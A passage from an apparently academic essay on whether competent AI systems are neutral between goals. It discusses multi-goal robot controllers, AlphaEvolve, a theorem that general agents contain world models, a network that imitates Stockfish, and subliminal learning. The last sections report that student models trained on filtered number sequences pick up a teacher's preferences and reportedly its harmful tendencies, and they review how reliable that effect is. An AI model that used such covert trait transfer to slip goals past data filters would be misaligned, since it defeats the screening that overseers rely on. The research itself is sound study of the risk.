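| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 | 393 |
| Running "cheetah" | 271 | 378 | 187 | 116 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 | 352 |
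| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 13 | 30 |

ICVF is well ahead of the simpler version at walking and well behind it at running. If some of these goals were simply harder to pursue competently, every method should do worst on the same ones. Zheng and colleagues suspect that their version does poorly with the cube because the reward is for a single outcome, which gives the system very little to build z from. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) addresses a related problem, that the system's reconstruction of a reward barely distinguishes the situations that matter from the background. It adds one training term that pushes the system to describe each situation with fewer features, and this improved the results in almost every domain tested.

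A perfect world model does not remove the unevenness either. Tirinzoni and colleagues also tested a planner that had the simulator's true physics and the true reward, so it had nothing to learn or compress. It matched TD3 at walking but got only 1% of TD3's score for handstands and 3% for holding both hands high. The planner tried out sequences of actions only 32 steps ahead, or about one second. That is long enough to plan the next stride but perhaps not to get into a handstand. This short horizon favoured some goals over others, although nobody intended it to.

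So far, the variation seems to come from the data, the compression and the shortcuts, but nobody can work out from these scores alone how much each contributes. Adding recordings of handstands while keeping everything else fixed would help to separate them. A more serious gap is that people chose all 45 goals, and all are things a person might ask a body to do. A test closer to Bostrom's thesis would include pointless goals, such as keeping the left elbow level with the right knee. That test would be easy to run, but it would still show only whether a system can serve a goal, because the controller can't reflect on whether the goal is worth pursuing.

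### Programs for any score a user can write down

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is given its goal as a program that scores other programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a user provides this evaluator along with instructions and a starting program. Language models propose changes to the code, the evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best correct versions become the starting points for further changes. The language models were trained before anyone wrote the evaluator, so here too general knowledge comes before the goal.

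Users have had AlphaEvolve optimize very different scores. The encryption project used it to look for faster code for computing on data without decrypting it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) used it to find mathematical constructions, and mentions other work that used it to prove that good approximate answers to certain problems are hard to compute. The approach doesn't depend on one company's system. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source successor, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

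The loop isn't designed for any particular goal, but it can use only some kinds of score. A computer must be able to calculate the score, and do so quickly enough to rate a great many programs. "Write a novel that people will still read in a century" meets neither requirement. The score must also distinguish bad programs from slightly less bad ones, or selection has no basis for choosing between them.

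This second requirement depends on how somebody writes the goal down. Take the workshop with a hundred turns. If the score is the number of paperclips, a program that always makes them gets 100, and one that builds once first gets 198, so selection favours the improvement. If the score is 1 for the largest possible number of paperclips and 0 for anything less, both programs get 0. The best programs are the same under either score, but only the number of paperclips tells the search that it is getting warmer. (A language model that understood the rules might of course write the best program straight away.)

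Writing a usable score can be most of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. The ACAS X team did something similar when it adjusted its cost function over nine rounds. As with the large chess tables, the difficulty is in achieving the goal rather than in having it.

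AlphaEvolve's training data also limits its neutrality between goals, in a less obvious way. Its language models learned from what people have written, and people have written far more about sorting lists than about most conceivable goals. As with the humanoid, the constructor accepts a wide range of goals but is more useful for some than for others.

### What a policy for many goals must contain

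AlphaEvolve returns a program optimized for one score, whereas Meta's controller is a single policy that accepts many goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows when a policy for many goals must contain a world model and how accurate that model must be.

They assume an environment with finitely many situations and at least two actions. The agent can observe which situation it is in and can reach any situation from any other. The chances of each result stay the same over time. The goals are sequences of stages, such as "reach the door, then press the button", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal with up to n stages, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its permitted failure rate.

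Suppose an action really leads to a certain result with probability P. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows the agent's policy can estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is one half and the agent succeeds at least half as often as an optimal agent on goals with up to 101 stages, the error is at most 0.1. With up to 10,001 stages, the error is at most 0.01. So even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it does this well on goals with enough stages.

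The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices, so nobody has to look inside the agent. Suppose a lever works only some of the time. We give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: pull the lever 100 times and have it work at most 60 times, or pull it 100 times and have it work more than 60 times. The two ways start with different actions, so the agent's first action shows which one it has chosen. A competent agent chooses the more likely one. We then repeat the choice with other numbers in place of 60. If the agent chooses "more than" for every number up to 69 and "at most" from 70 onwards, its policy implies that the lever works about 70% of the time.

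Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's assumption did not hold. The procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A policy for one goal can work with much less information about its environment. In the workshop, "always build" is best for having the most machines whether building doubles, triples or multiplies them by ten, so the rule shows only that building helps. "Build until the last turn, then make" is best for paperclips whenever building at least doubles the machines, so it reveals only a little more. But an agent that could also aim for exactly six machines, or exactly nine, would have to act differently depending on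 what building does.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal that concerns only the next step while its policy reveals nothing useful about the probabilities.

The theorem applies regardless of how the policy is stored. A large enough lookup table with a separate column for each goal would meet its conditions, and we could recover a world model from its entries. The borrowed competence in a table for one goal consists only of its constructor's conclusions, but a table for enough goals also contains what the constructor knew about the world. A planner that recovered the model could use it to work out good policies for goals that have no column.

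The proof needs only about n goals to recover each probability. This partly answers the worry, raised in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, that what an agent learns depends on what it values. Two agents with different sets of goals might have to learn the same facts about their environment, if each set is varied enough and requires planning over many steps. The proof doesn't guarantee this for an agent that has only ever had one goal.

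Richens and colleagues' theorem covers only environments that the agent can fully observe, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), judging by its title, extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. The 2025 theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information, which an agent may never use to plan. An agent that follows the table with a column for each goal wouldn't, since it only looks up the next action.

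## A network trained to copy a planner

Most strong chess engines search by trying out sequences of moves and evaluating the positions that result. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to imitate an engine's evaluations without searching. The network falls between a lookup table and a planner, because it learned from a long list of the engine's answers but also plays well in positions that were not on the list.

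Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, collected about 530 million positions from ten million games people played on Lichess. For every legal move in each position, they gave the chess engine Stockfish 16 a twentieth of a second to estimate the chance of winning. The 15.3 billion labelled moves fill 1.2 terabytes, and labelling them one at a time would take about 24 years.

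They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate from a position and a move. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction. The table compares networks of three sizes with Stockfish and with Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself. Network size is measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

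| Player | Searches | Puzzles solved | Lichess rating against bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, 9 million parameters | no | 88.9% | 2054 |
| Copy, 136 million | no | 94.5% | 2156 |
| Copy, 270 million | no | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Leela's value network alone | no | 95.9% | 2318 |
| Leela with search | yes | 99.6% | 2620 |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | yes | 99.8% | 2713 |

Against people, the largest copy reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It was still well short of its teacher. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 414 points below an opponent is expected to score about 8% against it. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons the copy did better against people than against bots: people resign lost games, bots may punish tactical slips more severely, and the two groups play each other too rarely for their ratings to be comparable.

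Some of the copy's weaknesses came from what the researchers left out of its inputs and labels. Its input was only the current position, so it could not detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. The labels gave every forced win the same score of 100%, so training did not favour mate in three moves over mate in five, and the copy sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. To fix this, the researchers consulted Stockfish whenever the copy rated its top five moves above 99%. If Stockfish also rated all five as winning, the program played Stockfish's top choice, so in those positions it still depended on Stockfish's competence during the game.

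### Positions the engine never labelled

Memorization cannot explain most of the copy's success. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. About 15% of the positions in another test were, but most of those came from the opening moves, where different games often reach the same positions.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of the same size to predict only Stockfish's best move, then tested it on stranger positions. Before training, they removed from the data about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn has promoted, such as those with three white queens.

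| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 71% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 68% |
| Ordinary positions from games | 100% | 56% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97% | 30% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96% | 23% |
| 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 rooks | 90% | 2% |

The figure for shuffled starts looks worse than it is, because many opening moves are good and 89% of the copy's choices were among Stockfish's top ten. Still, the copy's grasp of the rules carried over to strange positions much better than its strategy did. In tournaments against five weak settings of Stockfish, the copy came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960.

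The copy came last at Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The copy has no input indicating that Black's goal has changed, so it could only keep choosing the kinds of moves that are good in ordinary chess. It still won some games as Black because capturing pieces helps with both goals. (The paper reports 76 wins out of 250, but its full results, which include no draws, imply 45.) Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde either, so the opponents ran a version with the variant's rules built in. A programmer can give a planner a new goal by changing those rules, but a copy of this kind needs new labels and more training.

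### When competence stops being borrowed

Block expected a machine with general ways of learning to have intelligence of its own. The chess network learned by imitating another program's answers, so it isn't obvious whether he would credit it with its own intelligence. One possible sign of a system's own competence is success in cases that its source never labelled.

By that standard, the network has some competence of its own, while an exact table has none. Chollet says a program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possibility does not generalise at all, because it cannot encounter anything new. The standard is slightly unfair to a complete table, which fails only because it already covers every case.

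Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new to a system from those that are new to its developer as well. The network can handle positions that were not in its training data, but if we count Stockfish as part of the development, hardly any ordinary position is new in the second sense, because Stockfish could have labelled it in a second or two.

A copy can sometimes outperform its sources. Mészáros and colleagues describe earlier work in which a transformer learned to predict moves from a large collection of human games and played better than any individual player in the collection. It seems to have averaged out different players' mistakes and combined their strengths. The network trained to copy Stockfish learned from labels supplied by that engine alone, and Ruoss and colleagues think their method is unlikely to do much better than Stockfish.

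Another proposed mark is being much shorter than the table that would do the same job. *A computational extension to the Turing Test* (Dowe and Hajek, 1997) proposed adding such a requirement to the Turing test. As McDermott summarises it, the program must be of reasonable size, so that it compresses information about the world. Block's conversation machine would fail this requirement.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates how short a table can be. Suppose it has N rows, each storing an input and an output, and all 2N entries are different. Even with the most efficient code, the entries take at least

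2N × log₂(2N) bits.

A table can use shorter codes for entries that recur. If a program gives the right output for every row but takes less space than the table coded this way, it cannot be storing the rows.

The paperclip table for the three-turn workshop needs about 34 bits by this method, less than five characters of text, so a table may well be the shortest program for that workshop. With a hundred turns, the table needs about 73,000 bits, but the rule "build until the last turn, then make" doesn't get any longer.

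The method gives a size of at least 68 gigabytes for a table of the 15.3 billion labelled chess moves. At four bytes per parameter, the largest copy is about 1.1 gigabytes, so it can't be a list of the labels. The comparison somewhat favors the copy, because the copy reproduces the labels only approximately, and an approximate table could be smaller too.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes a table stores its inputs, but the Syzygy tables for seven chess pieces store only the results. A program calculates each position's place in the list from where the pieces stand. The formula would require about 2,700 terabytes for 424 trillion positions, but the files take up 18.4 terabytes, so the best real example of an optimal table would not count as a table by this test.

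A program's shortness also doesn't show whose competence is in it. A short program that succeeds in a vast number of cases can't have memorised them, but somebody else may have found the rule it uses. For example, the program that Chollet's engineer writes for an IQ-test task may be very short.

Chollet's own mark of intelligence is skill at acquiring new skills. A developer can give a system skill at a known task by supplying data, as in his video-game example, or by building in knowledge, as the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did. Chollet therefore measures intelligence by how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills, taking into account how unfamiliar the tasks are.

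An exact table scores zero on this measure, and the finished chess copy scores little better, since its parameters no longer change when it plays. Its skill came from 24 years' worth of engine time. The training procedure deserves more credit than the copy, because it could presumably train a network to play suicide chess just as well if given labels for that game, though it would need billions of them.

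A network also doesn't seem to need another engine's labels to play this well. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes transformers that the Leela project designed to play strongly rather than to copy a search program. According to Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's transformers of similar size play better than theirs and use less computation.

Not everyone accepts Chollet's measure as a definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's benchmark of abstract puzzles may test aptitude for such puzzles rather than general intelligence.

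Chollet's mark, skill at learning, still seems the best of the three for deciding whose competence it is. Success in new cases and shortness both come in degrees, and a good enough copy can have plenty of each. Skill at learning is harder to get by copying, because nobody can prepare answers to tasks that nobody has thought of.

But even a good general learner may not serve all goals equally well. Chollet mentions that people are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points, yet when asked for the longest route through the same points, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point. He attributes the skill at short routes to its overlap with navigation, which our ancestors needed. As with the Hex games, the difficulty is in achieving the goal, not in having it. Even so, a general intelligence evidently need not be a goal-neutral constructor.

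### What a student picks up from its teacher

If a copy can take on a planner's skill, it might take on the planner's own goals too. An exact table can reflect those goals only in how ties are broken, as in the workshop, where a constructor who loved machines could break the tie in favour of building. A learned copy could reflect them in more of its behaviour, because its training examples fix only some of that behaviour and the same parameters control the rest.

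A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how a preference could pass from a teacher to a student. Its output on a number task is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. Both parameters start at 0. We make the teacher by setting b to 1, which also raises its output on the number task to 1. We then train a student, starting with both parameters at 0, to match that output. Ordinary training moves both parameters equally, and they stop at one half each. The student's preference for owls is now one half, although nobody trained it on owls. If a third parameter set the student's preference instead, the same training would leave that preference at 0.

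In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported something like this in real language models and called it subliminal learning. They published the work in *Nature* in 2026. The description below follows *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), which repeated the experiment.

1. Tell a language model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This is the teacher.
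2. Have it continue thousands of sequences of numbers.
3. Throw out any answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls. This is the student.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student, trained on numbers from a model that had no such instruction.

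Cloud and colleagues found that students often took on the teacher's preference. They reported the same result when the training data was computer code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was a tendency towards harmful behaviour instead of a favourite animal.

The replication confirmed the basic effect, but the results varied widely. In one model, Qwen, the control student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers, compared with about 78% for the student of a Trump-loving teacher. But students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect. A simple statistical classifier, given one sequence from the teacher and one from the control, correctly identified which was which only about 53% of the time.

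van der Weijden and colleagues also replaced the numbers with chess moves, and the effect was generally weaker. One might think this is because chess moves can be right or wrong, whereas any random number is as good as another, so that every entry in the number task is a tie. That explanation is doubtful. The researchers checked only that the moves were written correctly, and most of the continuations were probably illegal. When they shrank the range of numbers from three digits to one, which leaves less room for a hidden signal, the effect usually grew.

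### How reliable the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a common training shortcut that leaves a model's own parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their Qwen experiments, the effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the wording around the question. Before training, the model named wolves in 8.9% of answers. A student of a wolf-loving teacher did so in 50.4% when the conversation opened with the same standard introduction as in training, and in 12.9% without it.

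That conclusion now looks too strong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect in Pythia, a much smaller model, when they trained all its parameters. They also varied how closely the teacher and the student were related. The table gives, for each pairing, the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students.

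| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared origin is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference when students learn from numbers. This fits both the two-parameter example and Cloud and colleagues' theory. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) explains that, under this theory, a student that starts close enough to its teacher will move towards the teacher's trait when it imitates the teacher's outputs. However, the proof covers only a single step of training, and real training takes many.

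Tang and colleagues often got their strongest results between different Pythia models after training the students for so long that they got worse at language generally. Most of the detailed experiments also used one small model and preferences for animals.

What is transferred may not always be a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that loved, thought about or hated owls or the colour crimson. In all three cases, the student came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's topic. But the students' stated favourites depended on the teacher's attitude. Students of crimson-loving teachers named crimson 65% of the time, against 3% for students of crimson-hating ones. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that preferences for related things also rise, often by more than the preference for the teacher's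 own favourite. The student seems to pick up a general tendency towards a topic, only part of which resembles wanting something.

### Whether the goal is a separate part

In backward induction, anyone can change the goal by editing the line of code that states it. A network trained to copy the planner has no such line, because each training label already combines the rules of chess with the aim of winning.

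Some of the separation may remain if the labels are scores. Ruoss and colleagues' network predicts the chance of winning after every legal move, so a program could play to lose by choosing the move with the lowest prediction. This would probably work quite well against an opponent trying to win, as Stockfish assumes. It would work badly if both sides wanted to lose, since every prediction would rest on a false assumption about the replies. The copy that Mészáros and colleagues trained would be harder to use for losing, because it learned only which move is best, and the moves it gives the lowest probability include illegal ones as well as bad ones.

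Someone who wants a planner's skill without its goals might train a new system on the planner's answers after removing every mention of those goals. Experiments on subliminal learning show that this precaution can fail. Using a student from a different model family helps when the student learns from the teacher's finished answers, but it helps less when the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives each possible next word, which carry more information. Tang and colleagues trained students on these probabilities and found that a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of them, a teacher made from another model had more influence than one made from the student's own model.

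This looks like a small, real case of Christiano's worry that apparently generic behaviour may reflect the goals of the system that produced it, since a list of random numbers is about as generic as behaviour gets. But the worry counts against the strong form of the thesis only if reflecting a goal makes an agent less competent, and a teacher that loves owls presumably continues a list of numbers as well as any other teacher.

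However, training on these numbers can have side effects on the student. In the replication, Qwen gave a proper one-word answer about its favourite animal 99% of the time before training and after the control training, but only about half the time after learning from animal-loving teachers. A favourite animal is also barely a goal, since a model can answer "owl" without doing anything for owls. The transfer of harmful tendencies that Cloud and colleagues reported is more relevant to orthogonality. A direct test would give a teacher a long-term goal and a difficult skill, train students on the skill alone, and check whether the students that learned the skill best were also the ones that adopted the goal.
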